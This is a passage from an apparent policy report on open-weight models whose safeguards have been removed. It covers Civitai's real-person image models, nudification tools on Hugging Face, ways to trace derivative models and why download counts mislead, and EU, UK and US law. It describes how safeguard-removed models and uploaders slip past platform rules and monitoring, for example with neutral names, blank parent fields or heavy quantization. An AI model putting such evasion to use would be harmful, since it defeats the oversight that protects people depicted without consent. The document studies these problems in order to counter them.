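Civitai's suppliers began to pressure it in 2023. According to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*, 404 Media published internal messages showing that OctoML, the cloud company that ran image generation for the site, knew of sexual images of real people and of material that could count as child pornography. OctoML first tried a filter that blocked all explicit content, then ended the relationship that December. Models of real people stayed on the site, and their number kept growing for another year.

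Payment companies had more effect. In spring 2025, under pressure from them, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes. It also stopped people from earning money on content that showed real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site had nevertheless lost its card processor, and that from 23 May users would no longer be able to buy Buzz or start memberships by card.

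The same month, Civitai announced that it would ban all models designed to imitate real people. It cited payment pressure and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Wagner and Cetinic point out that the announcement focused on compliance and contained little about the ethics.

### Where did the models go?

Users started saving the models before Civitai announced the ban. They began organising on Discord earlier in May, when the site first signalled that its policies would have to change, and worked faster once it gave uploaders a short period before removal. 404 Media later found about 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, roughly 15% of the number on Civitai at the start of the year. Hawkins and colleagues had found only 197 on Hugging Face in late 2024, although their search was much narrower.

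Hugging Face's written rules were stricter than Civitai's had been. They already prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people represented, which Hawkins and colleagues think rules out nearly any model of this kind. The users who moved the models evidently cared more about whether anyone would enforce the rules than about what was prohibited.

Other makers moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site for image models. In July 2025 it also restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, and it too blamed payment processors. Tensor.Art called the restrictions temporary. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that makers were running out of easy places to host their work.

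Ghosh and colleagues also still found both explicit and non-explicit fakes of real people on Civitai when they wrote their paper in January 2026. The researchers did not count the fakes, so there could have been a few overlooked items or a large collection.

### Do people still need a model of the person?

In July 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics published tests of image-editing tools on Hugging Face Spaces, interactive pages where visitors can run a model in their browser. An adapter has to be trained on a set of pictures before it can imitate someone, but an editing tool needs only one photograph and no training. A ban on models of real people doesn't cover these tools, because they weren't made to imitate anyone in particular.

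The researchers tested nine highly ranked editing tools on an AI-generated picture of a woman, so that no real person would be harmed. Seven produced a partly nude version in response to a plain request, according to IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*. The nine tools are a fair guide to what a visitor looking for an editing tool would find, but they can't represent the site's millions of models, most of which don't make images. The summary in Moon's (2026) *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* greatly overstates the result by applying it to most of the site's models. AI Forensics also looked for moderation on a larger group of Spaces and found it on only 3%, according to Stan's (2026) *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

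AI Forensics measured demand by setting up Spaces that looked like editing tools but produced nothing. The Spaces received more than 1,000 requests in seven days, and 73% of them were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% involved apparent minors. That implies at least 600 such attempts and about 50 sexual requests involving apparent minors. Women made up 95% of the people targeted.

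These requests may have come from a much smaller number of people, since someone who gets no result is likely to try again. The sample may also be unusual, because users whose requests are refused elsewhere have a reason to try unfamiliar tools. It therefore does not show that three quarters of all image editing on Hugging Face is sexual. But even a few dozen people sending such requests to an obscure page within a week would indicate real demand.

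IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* notes that AI Forensics criticizes Hugging Face for leaving safeguards to each Space's developer, when most developers add none. AI Forensics doesn't accuse Hugging Face of making the models, but it wants the platform to filter requests and scan the resulting images. This is much more practical than controlling a downloaded model, because a Space normally runs on servers that Hugging Face provides. Filters would make mistakes, for instance with medical pictures or classical nudes, but they would stop many plain requests typed into a web page. Most of the requests AI Forensics recorded seem to have been of that kind.

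The French high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator Arcom, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

### What did payment pressure achieve that site rules had not?

Payment companies got Civitai to change its rule on models of real people. For more than two years the site had allowed these models while banning the suggestive pictures many of them could make, and better enforcement of that ban would have left most of the models online. Civitai could enforce a rule when it wanted to. By its own account it had blocked 400 attempted uploads of models designed for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models meant to produce photorealistic images of minors. Its tolerance of models that imitate adults was therefore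 mostly a choice, and it became expensive once the site could no longer sell Buzz or new memberships by card.

The pressure worked on the company but had little effect on the people making the models. They had earned four cents per model in tips, so they had little income to lose, and many moved elsewhere. They did lose a convenient site with millions of visitors, a search function and a market for requests. This may have reduced casual use considerably, but nobody has measured the change because the main datasets all end by January 2025, before the ban.

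New laws may have contributed, since Civitai cited them too. But the earlier restrictions on content showing real people followed pressure from payment companies, and Tensor.Art blamed payment processors for its restrictions two months later. The card companies probably determined at least the timing.

Payment companies are a poor substitute for a rule about consent. Their pressure also led Tensor.Art to restrict all pornographic models, including those that show only invented adults, who can't be harmed in the same way. The companies have been inconsistent too. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported that Stripe refused customers in the adult industry while processing payments for sites that made non-consensual AI pornography. A woman whose face is on one of these sites has no standing to ask a card company for help, and a maker of lawful erotic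 art has no obvious way to appeal a company's decision.

Card companies' influence also depends on whether a site needs card payments from the people who use these models. Hugging Face lets anyone download public models for free and earns money from business customers, so a card company probably has less power over it. Visitors can generally try a public editing tool there without paying, so there is no payment for a card company to refuse.

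## What can outside observers monitor?

Outside observers can see which models people publish on open hubs and how the uploaders describe them. They can't see who runs a model or what that person asks it. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that nobody can generally monitor an open-weight model from one place. Observers therefore depend on indirect signals:

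| Signal | What it can reveal | Main weakness | Can an uploader leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and tags | The maker's stated purpose | Labels may be missing or wrong | Yes, with a neutral name |
| Declared parent | The model's claimed origin | Nobody verifies it | Yes, by leaving a field blank |
| Download count | Demand for one repository | Requests are not people | Not easily, but a new repository starts at zero |
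| Weights | Descent from a known model | Descent doesn't show purpose | No, though heavy alteration can hide descent |
| Application code | What programmers build with a model | Covers only public projects | Programmers can, by keeping code private |
| Forum discussion | Motives, complaints and reputation | Most users never post | Only their own posts |

### Names, tags and declared parents

Names and tags are the easiest signal to collect, because a program can search millions of repositories for a few words. The results depend on which words it searches for. Of the 55 terms in the 10a Labs census, 12 were signs of missing safeguards only in some contexts, and the search would probably have missed a model described only in Russian. A maker who doesn't need strangers to find a model can also give it a neutral name and send the link to friends.

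The graph method of Lin and colleagues can expose such a model through its declared parent or dataset. But about three quarters of Hugging Face's repositories have no usable entry for the parent. *modelDNA* reports that the platform once asked volunteers to fill the gaps by hand. Some gaps have innocent causes. In the 10a Labs census, 6.3% of the entries had no identifiable base model, mostly because someone had converted a model with an invented name without recording its source.

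### Why are downloads not users?

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the platform counts every request for certain files in a repository, by default a small settings file, as a download. Requests for information about one of these files, rather than the file itself, also count, so a program that checks for a newer version can raise the count without fetching any weights. Every GGUF file counts separately, so someone who copies a whole repository with twelve quantized versions of a model adds twelve downloads.

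Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes download figures as "not deduplicated by user". A count of 10,950 could come from 10,950 people, or from 30 machines that each download the model once a day for a year. Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats* describes a stricter rule for datasets, which counts everything one internet address requests within five minutes as a single download. That rule would still count the 30 machines again every day.

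The count can also be too low. If people fetch only the weights and never request one of the selected files, the count can stay at zero, according to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*. The hub records nothing after the download. Each repository has its own count, so anyone who wants the total for one model has to find all its copies first.

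Even all-time download totals can fall. In June 2026, a programmer who recorded them daily found that one Qwen model's total had dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days. Two other models' totals fell by 3.6% and 10.4%. Someone replied in the thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), that this was a known issue and the team was working on it. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Hugging Face had removed automated traffic, corrected an old mistake or made a new one. Researchers who estimate new downloads by subtracting one day's total from the next should be wary of small changes.

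Hugging Face has much better data. It can supply a log with one line per request, including the country, the region and a scrambled user ID or internet address, which would allow a reasonable estimate of how many separate people or machines downloaded a model. However, it sells these logs only as an extra for large business customers, and only for models that the customer has published, so a researcher can't buy the log for somebody else's safeguard-removed model.

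### What do the weights reveal?

An uploader who leaves out every label still has to publish the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay close to its parent's. Two models trained separately from scratch have unrelated weights, even if their matrices have the same shape.

*modelDNA*, a free tool from two independent researchers, uses this. It samples fixed positions in a model's matrices (100–300 MB of data for a model of about 15 GB) and compares the samples with stored ones from 37 well-known base models. One of its four measures is cosine similarity, which Laufer and colleagues applied to metadata. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines the four measures into a probability and identifies a parent model only if that probability is at least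 0.90.

The tool's developers tested it on 15 real models whose publishers had documented the parent. They scored two separately because they expected the tool to give no answer for them. It identified the right parent for all of the other 13 and gave no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. These results are encouraging, but the test was small. No false alarms in 107 comparisons is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.8%. At that rate, making one comparison for each of 2 million unrelated models would produce about 56,000 false alarms.

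The tool can sometimes recover the proportions of a merge if the user supplies the candidate parent models. For a merge with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. When the list of candidates was incomplete, it attributed 44% of another model to a grandparent. The tool did not classify that result as a merge, but a reader could still mistake the 44% for a mixing proportion.

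The tool can't trace every derivative to its base model. In distillation, a maker trains a new model on another model's outputs, so the two share no weights. The tool also found no match for a 48-layer model built by extending a 32-layer one. At 4 bits or fewer, rounding can change the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does, and the tool then can't distinguish a compressed copy of the original from a compressed fine-tune. This makes safeguard-removed models harder to identify, because most of them are compressed copies. Even when the tool finds a match, someone still has to run the model to learn whether it refuses harmful requests, because a medical fine-tune and a safeguard-removed model may both match Llama.

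*modelDNA* takes about two minutes to sample a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a hundred computers could sample the 2.75 million models on Hugging Face in about 38 days. Comparing each with 37 base models would take around 100 million small calculations and would identify the original base of many models, but not their immediate parents. Comparing every model with every other would take 3.8 trillion, and Casper and colleagues consider a full map of the hub infeasible with present methods. They also want better ways to handle merges and uploaders who deliberately hide a model's origin.

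Developers could help observers trace derivatives by planting a hidden mark in a model's weights before release, but quantizing, fine-tuning or merging the model can make current marks undetectable. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of 16 prominent language, image and video models and found no mention of a method for tracing derivatives, although some developers may use one without saying so.

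### Can researchers rebuild a family tree?

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test whether one model is the child of another. They take the weights of the suspected parent (θ_P), those of the child (θ_C) and the weights from which the parent's own training began (θ₀), and use them to build a third model:

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

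If a weight began at 0.40 and is 0.50 in the parent and 0.53 in the child, it is 0.37 in the third model. This model is meant to represent what the child changed or forgot. For language models, the researchers put the same questions to all three and turned the answers into lists of numbers. A small network, trained on pairs with known parentage, then combined the child's list with the third model's. If the result was close enough to the parent's list, the test classified the pair as parent and child.

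The researchers tested this on more than 500 image classifiers of one type, on image generators, and on language models from Hugging Face. The language models included 22 fine-tuned variants from the Llama 3.1 8B family and 49 from the Qwen2.5 1.5B family. The method recognised 97% of true pairs in the Llama family and 99% in the Qwen family, with false-alarm rates of 2% and 1%. An older method recognised about 80% in both families, with false-alarm rates of 33% and 21%.

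This test would suit a dispute between two companies better than a search of a model hub, where an observer often doesn't know which parent to suspect. Shang and colleagues assume that a trusted authority receives the suspected parent and supporting evidence, including its starting weights. Similarity also fades with each generation. Among the image classifiers, typical scores were 0.83–0.88 for a parent, 0.54–0.57 for a grandparent and 0.39–0.45 for a great-grandparent, while unrelated pairs mostly scored below 0.20. Laufer and colleagues found lineages nearly 40 generations long on Hugging Face. Detection also fell with distillation, to 76% for a fairly good distilled copy of a classifier and 36% for a poor one.

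Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, try to recover a whole tree at once without looking at the weights. They need only the probability that each model gives to a chosen piece of text. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems raises the probability of the correct answers to those problems, and the model's descendants tend to inherit the increase. For each possible parent f and child m, the researchers measure the average gain δ on every task, then calculate

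s(f → m) = δ₍₁₎ − max(δ₍₂₎, |δ_min|)

where δ₍₁₎ is the largest gain, δ₍₂₎ the second largest and δ_min the lowest value, which may be a loss. A true parent should differ from its child by just one task. Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on translation. Compared with the mathematics model, the final model gains 0.5 on translation and nothing elsewhere, so the score is 0.5. Compared with the base, it gains 0.8 on mathematics and 0.5 on translation, for a score of 0.3. The mathematics model is the better candidate. A program then chooses the tree with the highest total score.

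Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 small trees they built from three base models and seven tasks, with seven or nine models in each tree. The method found the right parent 74% of the time when the researchers had the actual training examples, and 56% of the time with fresh examples of the same kind. Guessing that every model descends directly from the base would have been right 32% of the time. On the trees grown from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the method with fresh examples was right only 23% of the time, worse than that guess.

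The method also assumes that no model is missing from the tree, that every model has one parent, and that the observer knows all the fine-tuning tasks. The main results assume a known base model, though the researchers offer a way to estimate it. These assumptions often fail on public hubs. People delete models or keep them private, merges have several parents, and many model cards don't describe the training data. If the mathematics model in the example had disappeared, the program would still have to attach its child to another model and would name the wrong parent.

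When the researchers compared weights directly, they found every link in every tree, but not which model came first. Comparing weights looks like the better starting point for a public hub, where anyone can read them. The probability method is more useful for models that a company offers only as a service.

### Why does a good detector raise so many false alarms?

Suppose someone builds a detector for safeguard-removed models and runs it on 2 million models, 12,000 of which are relevant. The detector recognises 95% of the relevant models (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the others (its specificity). It flags

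- 0.95 × 12,000 = 11,400 relevant models
- 0.01 × 1,988,000 = 19,880 other models

The detector flags 31,280 models in total, but only 36% of them are relevant, and it misses another 600 relevant models. Installing every flagged model to check it, at ten minutes each, would take one machine about seven months.

The problem arises because relevant models are so rare. In a test with 1,000 relevant models and 1,000 others, the same detector would flag 950 of the relevant models and 10 of the others, so 99% of its flags would be right. Lin and colleagues tested their graph method on equal numbers of the two kinds, so its 98.85% accuracy would not carry over to a search of the whole hub. The false-alarm rates of 1% and 2% that Shang and colleagues report would also be too high for such a search.

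Catching every relevant model would raise the share of flagged models that are relevant only from 36% to 38%. Reducing false alarms by raising specificity to 99.9% would bring it to 85%. An observer could also search for suspicious names first and run the detector only on the results. Most of those models would be relevant, so false alarms would matter much less, but the search would miss the unlabelled models that the detector was meant to find.

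### Application code and forums

Application code reveals more about a model's purpose than anything attached to the model. The description on a chat model's page may be only that it answers everything, while the documentation of a program built on it may describe a phishing tool and where to get the model. 10a Labs argues that application code also reveals more about actual use, but code shows what someone made possible, and the program may have no users. People had made about 1,800 copies of the projects in the census for their own use or development, and what they did with the copies is unknown.

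Programmers can leave this signal out as easily as uploaders can omit a tag. They can keep the code private or store the model's name in an unpublished settings file. Some projects tell users to choose an "uncensored" model during installation, so the model's name doesn't have to appear in the code.

Forum discussion can show why people want a model and what goes wrong with it, even when the uploader says nothing. It can also expose false claims. In September 2024, members of the open-model community compared the weights of Reflection-70B, marketed as a breakthrough fine-tune, and found that its makers' claims didn't hold up. *modelDNA* observes that such investigations have depended on someone with the right skills having free time.

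People have little reason to post about a model they are satisfied with, and good reason not to if they have something to hide. A researcher who joins a private Discord server will see more, but their presence may change what members are willing to say.

### Who is watching?

Academics have described their methods most carefully, but usually in single studies that end when the paper is finished. Security companies publish more often, but they have something to sell. Alice, for example, warns on its website that "any teenager around the world" can download an altered model and get instructions for a pipe bomb. It also describes protecting the safeguards of commercial models as an important part of its work. This commercial interest is a reason to want the data behind Alice's figures, though it doesn't make them wrong. 10a Labs, also a security company, did disclose that it had never measured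 its classifier's errors.

People at non-profits can also have a stake in what they recommend. *Guardrails Under Test* calls for specialists to design public safety tests. Adam Hadley, who wrote it, directs a programme of that kind at Tech Against Terrorism and also runs an AI company. But he reasonably complains that public leaderboards compare models' abilities within hours of a release, while developers mostly test safety in private, by their own standards.

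In the United States, the subject has official attention from NCITE, a counterterrorism centre. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) describes the centre as part of the Department of Homeland Security's work and says it leads national research on how terrorists adapt new technology. UNO (2026), the Nebraska university that runs the centre, mentions a recent brief on altered models and plans for more work with federal partners. A centre with this mission will look for extremist uses first, so its demonstrations are a poor guide to what most users do.

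Hugging Face can see more of its own hub than anyone else can, including request logs that outsiders lack. But it has commercial reasons for caution, since publishers and business customers pay for its services and a monthly count of harmful models would attract bad publicity. Developers can see the hub's public pages but not what happens after a download.

All these observers have similar blind spots. 10a Labs says its census didn't cover ModelScope, Gitee (a Chinese code platform), private repositories, self-hosted models or direct downloads. Lin and colleagues searched ModelScope, but only for models already on their list. Nobody has counted the files shared in private groups, and observers get no signal from a model on an offline computer.

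### Should someone publish regular figures?

There is a strong case for publishing regular counts, because the existing ones use different definitions and dates, which makes it hard to tell growth from a change of method. One team could run the same search every month, keep the metadata of models that later disappear, and report originals and copies separately. It could also run a random sample of the listed models to estimate the share that actually lack safeguards. A sample of 385 is enough to estimate this to within about five percentage points, and one machine could install that many in less than three days.

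None of this requires information about the people who download models, but request logs could expose it. Even if nobody can reverse a scrambled user ID, it may link all of one person's requests, and for a rarely downloaded model the region might be enough to identify someone. The people in those logs would include novelists, security researchers and doctors. If they thought someone was watching, some would move to places that observers can't see, making the measurements worse. Logs are hard to justify for routine counting, although a platform could publish a rounded number of separate downloaders without releasing the logs.

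Publishing a list of models is riskier than publishing totals. A list of models with "uncensored" in their names adds little to what the hub's own search already shows. A list is more dangerous if it ranks models by how readily they answer harmful requests, or includes models whose names don't show that they are uncensored. The 10a Labs report names some of the busiest accounts and most widely used models, which lets others check its work but also helps newcomers find them. A list can also harm innocent makers. If someone published every model flagged by the detector in the example, nearly 20,000 entries would be false accusations.

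To guard against false accusations, *modelDNA* presents its results as statistical consistency with a parent model, never as proof of copying. Its developers had seen an anonymous group publish a correlation of 0.927 between a Huawei model and an Alibaba model in 2025. Huawei denied the connection, and people argued for days before anyone compared the figure with the 0.3–0.7 typical of unrelated models.

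A sensible compromise is to publish totals, methods and error rates, and to share the underlying list only with researchers who agree to protect it. The public couldn't fully check the published figures, so at least one of those researchers should be independent of the team that made the list and free to publish a different total.

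## What can laws and model developers do?

Laws can apply to companies that release models, sites that host them and people who make tools for producing abuse imagery, but they place almost no duties on a hobbyist who removes a language model's refusals and shares the result. Developers can leave some dangerous knowledge out of a model and make its safeguards harder to remove, but they can't guarantee that the safeguards will stay in place once the weights are public.

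These are the main rules as of December 2026:

| Rule | Whom it mainly affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose AI models | Developers and, rarely, modifiers | Apply since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material | Suppliers and professional users | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
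| UK offences for image generators made for abuse | People who make, hold or supply them | Passed in April 2026; the child abuse offence was not yet in force on 25 August |
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images, and platforms | Criminal offence since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 |
| California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | In force since January 2026 |
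| Texas's AI law, HB 149 | Makers and distributors of AI systems | In force since January 2026 |

### What must the original developer do?

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model and supplies it in the EU under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

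An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Training takes about three multiplications per weight for each token, each with an addition, so a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the model's developer is a provider.

Providers must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If they release the weights under a genuinely free licence, they can skip the documentation. None of these duties requires providers to make the model refuse any request.

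Under the EU AI Act, safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must test these models, including with adversarial prompts, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Openly licensed models are not exempt from these duties.

Very capable models can fall below this threshold. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk, but only case by case.

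According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office responsible for enforcement relies mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

The United States has no comparable federal law. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised the government not to restrict open weights yet. It recommended collecting evidence about their risks and preparing to act if the evidence became strong enough. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned this advice. His AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models and presented them as a way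 to spread American technology and values.

The agency's advice made sense only if someone did the monitoring, and academics and security companies have produced most of the counts of altered models. Members of the House saw demonstrations of altered models in April and September 2026, but these briefings did not impose duties on anyone.

California went further than the federal government. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must report serious safety incidents. The law covers both open and closed models but doesn't forbid open releases. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, so laws like this one may end up in court.

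### When does a modifier become a provider?

Someone who changes a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. The AI Act doesn't specify when this happens, but the European Commission's guidelines limit it to changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that took more than a third of the computing used to train the original as a practical sign of such a change.

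For the 8-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens, or about 20,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is 1/500,000 of the threshold. Reaching the threshold would require training on 5 trillion tokens. LoRA takes even less computing, and merging, quantizing and direct editing take hardly any.

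Modifiers who can't find or estimate the original figure use a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²³ for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. The fine-tune in the example is still about 70,000 times smaller than the lower threshold.

The European Commission had a reasonable motive for using a proportion. Training a large model on the same data takes more computing than training a small one, so a fixed threshold would affect modifiers differently depending on the model's size. The Commission also acknowledged that few current modifications would qualify, and it wrote in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

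However, removing safeguards takes very little computing. Fine-tuning a model on 10 million tokens of bomb-making instructions uses the same amount of computing as fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens of medical advice. The threshold also applies to each modifier separately, so ten people could each add a tenth of the original computing to a model, one after another, without any of them becoming a provider.

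A regulator could argue that stripping the safeguards from a very capable model is a significant change in systemic risk, however little computing it takes. The computing threshold is only indicative, the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on what the Act means. But the Commission's reasoning suggests that responsibility for this risk lies with the original developer. The Commission justifies giving people who heavily modify a model their own safety duties partly on the grounds that the original provider could not reasonably foresee the new risks. Anyone who publishes a model's weights today can easily foresee that somebody will remove its refusals.

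Becoming a provider would change little for most modifiers. Their duties cover only the modification, and if they publish under a free licence, they mainly need a copyright policy and a summary of the data they added. The Act concerns models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. This probably excludes many hobbyists, but the Act would cover a company that gives a model away to attract customers.

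Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose adding a risk test to the computing threshold. A modifier would have to consider whether the change creates a new danger or worsens an existing one. The original developer would test the base model in general conditions, and the modifier would test the modified version in its intended setting. Keeping a copy of the base model lets people work out who caused a problem. If the base model refuses a request and the modified version answers it, the modification is the likely cause.

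A rule based on danger would fit safeguard removal much better than one based on a count of operations. It would also be harder to apply, because a hobbyist can calculate the amount of computing used in a minute but may disagree with a regulator about what counts as a danger. Most people who publish models with safeguards removed publish only one, and few of them seem likely to write a risk assessment.

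Hacker and Holweg also argue that someone who substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells access to an altered model could therefore face a claim, while a volunteer who uploads the same weights probably could not.

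### Can a tool itself be illegal?

The clearest new rules concern tools for making abuse imagery. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April. Its section on *Child sexual abuse image-generators* makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. According to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the maximum sentence is five years in prison and the offence applies across the UK.

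*Online Safety*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that making, holding and distributing the images was already illegal in the UK, but a model fine-tuned to produce them was not. The Act also creates an offence for generators of fake intimate images of a person, aimed partly at "nudification" apps. The offence covers programs, services and "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to include an adapter file.

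On 25 August 2026, the official text of *Child sexual abuse image-generators* was still labelled "prospective". The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) page on the government's legislation site explains that this label means the provision has never come into force or has no start date for its changes. Police therefore could not yet use the offence four months after the Act passed.

Testing needs separate legal treatment because investigating a suspected generator requires possessing it. The government planned a defence for the communications regulator and the intelligence agencies, and a power to authorise other organisations to test models. Without that authorisation, a researcher who downloads a suspicious model to study it could be taking a legal risk.

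The EU addressed the problem through its AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) bans supplying an AI system whose purpose is to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers a system with another purpose if it can foreseeably and repeatably produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

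This second test matters for image-editing tools because their makers can always say they intended a harmless use. AI Forensics got partly nude pictures from most of the tools it tested, so their developers would have difficulty arguing that nobody could have foreseen this. However, the ban covers only images that reveal intimate parts, such as genitals or female breasts, or show explicit sexual activity, so it leaves out other partial nudity.

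It is less clear how the ban applies to shared image adapters. A court might decide that uploading an adapter does not count as supplying an AI system, since an adapter does nothing without its base model. The developer of the base model could argue that a user who has to train a new adapter to imitate someone is making a significant technical modification. That argument looks weak if the training takes an evening on a gaming computer.

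EU lawmakers made some allowance for open-weight developers, writing that a provider's response to known misuse should be reasonable given how it released the system, and citing open-source releases as an example. A company that hosts an image generator can add a filter the same day, while a developer who has already published the weights can only improve the next version and warn people about the old one. The ban also largely does not affect language models, because it covers images, video, audio and similar material.

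In the United States, Texas forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The word "sole" makes this law much narrower than the EU's test, since a maker can usually point to some other use. The UK rules cover more private conduct than either, because possession alone can be a crime. But they depend on what someone made or adapted the tool for, so they don't cover a general image model that merely lacks good safeguards.

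No comparable rule covers software that removes refusals from language models, and one would be difficult to write. An image generator trained to produce child abuse images has no lawful use outside testing and investigation, but people may use an altered language model to write a murder scene for a novel as well as a phishing email. A ban on the software would also have to distinguish it from ordinary fine-tuning programs, which can produce the same result.

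### What must hosts and users do?

The site that stores a model is not normally its provider under the AI Act. The European Commission gives the example of a developer who uploads a model to somebody else's repository and remains the provider. Hugging Face therefore doesn't have to write documentation for millions of models that it didn't make.

Hosts have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. A host can lose its protection from liability if it learns of illegal content and doesn't act quickly. Since 2 December 2026, a regulator or a victim has been able to send a host a notice arguing that a nudification tool is illegal in itself. This could be the ban's most useful effect, because a host is much easier to find than an anonymous uploader. Such notices would do little about altered language models, which are generally legal, so their removal depends on each platform's own rules.

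The American Take It Down Act gives victims a faster procedure, but it covers only images, not model files. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content must remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and try to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule. A woman who finds an adapter trained on her face can demand the removal of any intimate sample pictures posted with it, but the platform can leave the adapter up. Someone can then use it to make more pictures faster than she can report them.

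Since January 2026, California law has let victims sue people and companies that knowingly help create or distribute sexual deepfakes, including some suppliers of services to deepfake sites. Payment companies had already shown with Civitai how much influence suppliers can have, and a legal duty at least lets victims bring claims themselves.

Rules for users mostly concern what they do with a model. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or generated. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. Fraud, hacking and planning an attack are crimes whatever software a person uses.

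The EU ban on use applies only to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A man who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph would fall under national criminal law instead. Another EU directive requires every member state, by June 2027, to criminalise publishing such images where this is likely to cause serious harm. It doesn't require them to criminalise making an image that nobody else sees.

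### Do developers enforce their licences?

Some licences forbid modifications that the law allows, such as Meta's usage policy for Llama 3.2, which prohibits people from intentionally removing the model's safety measures. But Meta and other developers seldom enforce such terms in public. In March 2023 Meta had GitHub take down a program that downloaded the leaked LLaMA weights, which shows that a company can act when it wants to. No developer seems to have publicly sued anyone for removing a model's refusals, although Llama is among the most common bases for models modified in this way.

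A lawsuit would be expensive and might fail. The developer would have to identify an anonymous uploader, possibly in another country, and show what the breach of the licence had cost. Copyright also may not protect model weights, since a training program sets the numbers rather than a human author. If it doesn't, a licence may bind only the people who agreed to it, and not someone who downloaded a copy from a third party.

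Developers could still ask hubs to remove models that break their licence terms, which is cheaper than going to court. But many of the most popular base models have licences that allow people to remove refusals. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, neither of which restricts how people use the models.

EU rules also give developers a reason to keep their licences permissive. The European Commission doesn't regard a licence as free and open-source if it withholds the right to use, modify or redistribute the model. A developer who bars commercial use, for example, has to produce the documentation that other open developers can skip.

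### What can developers do before release?

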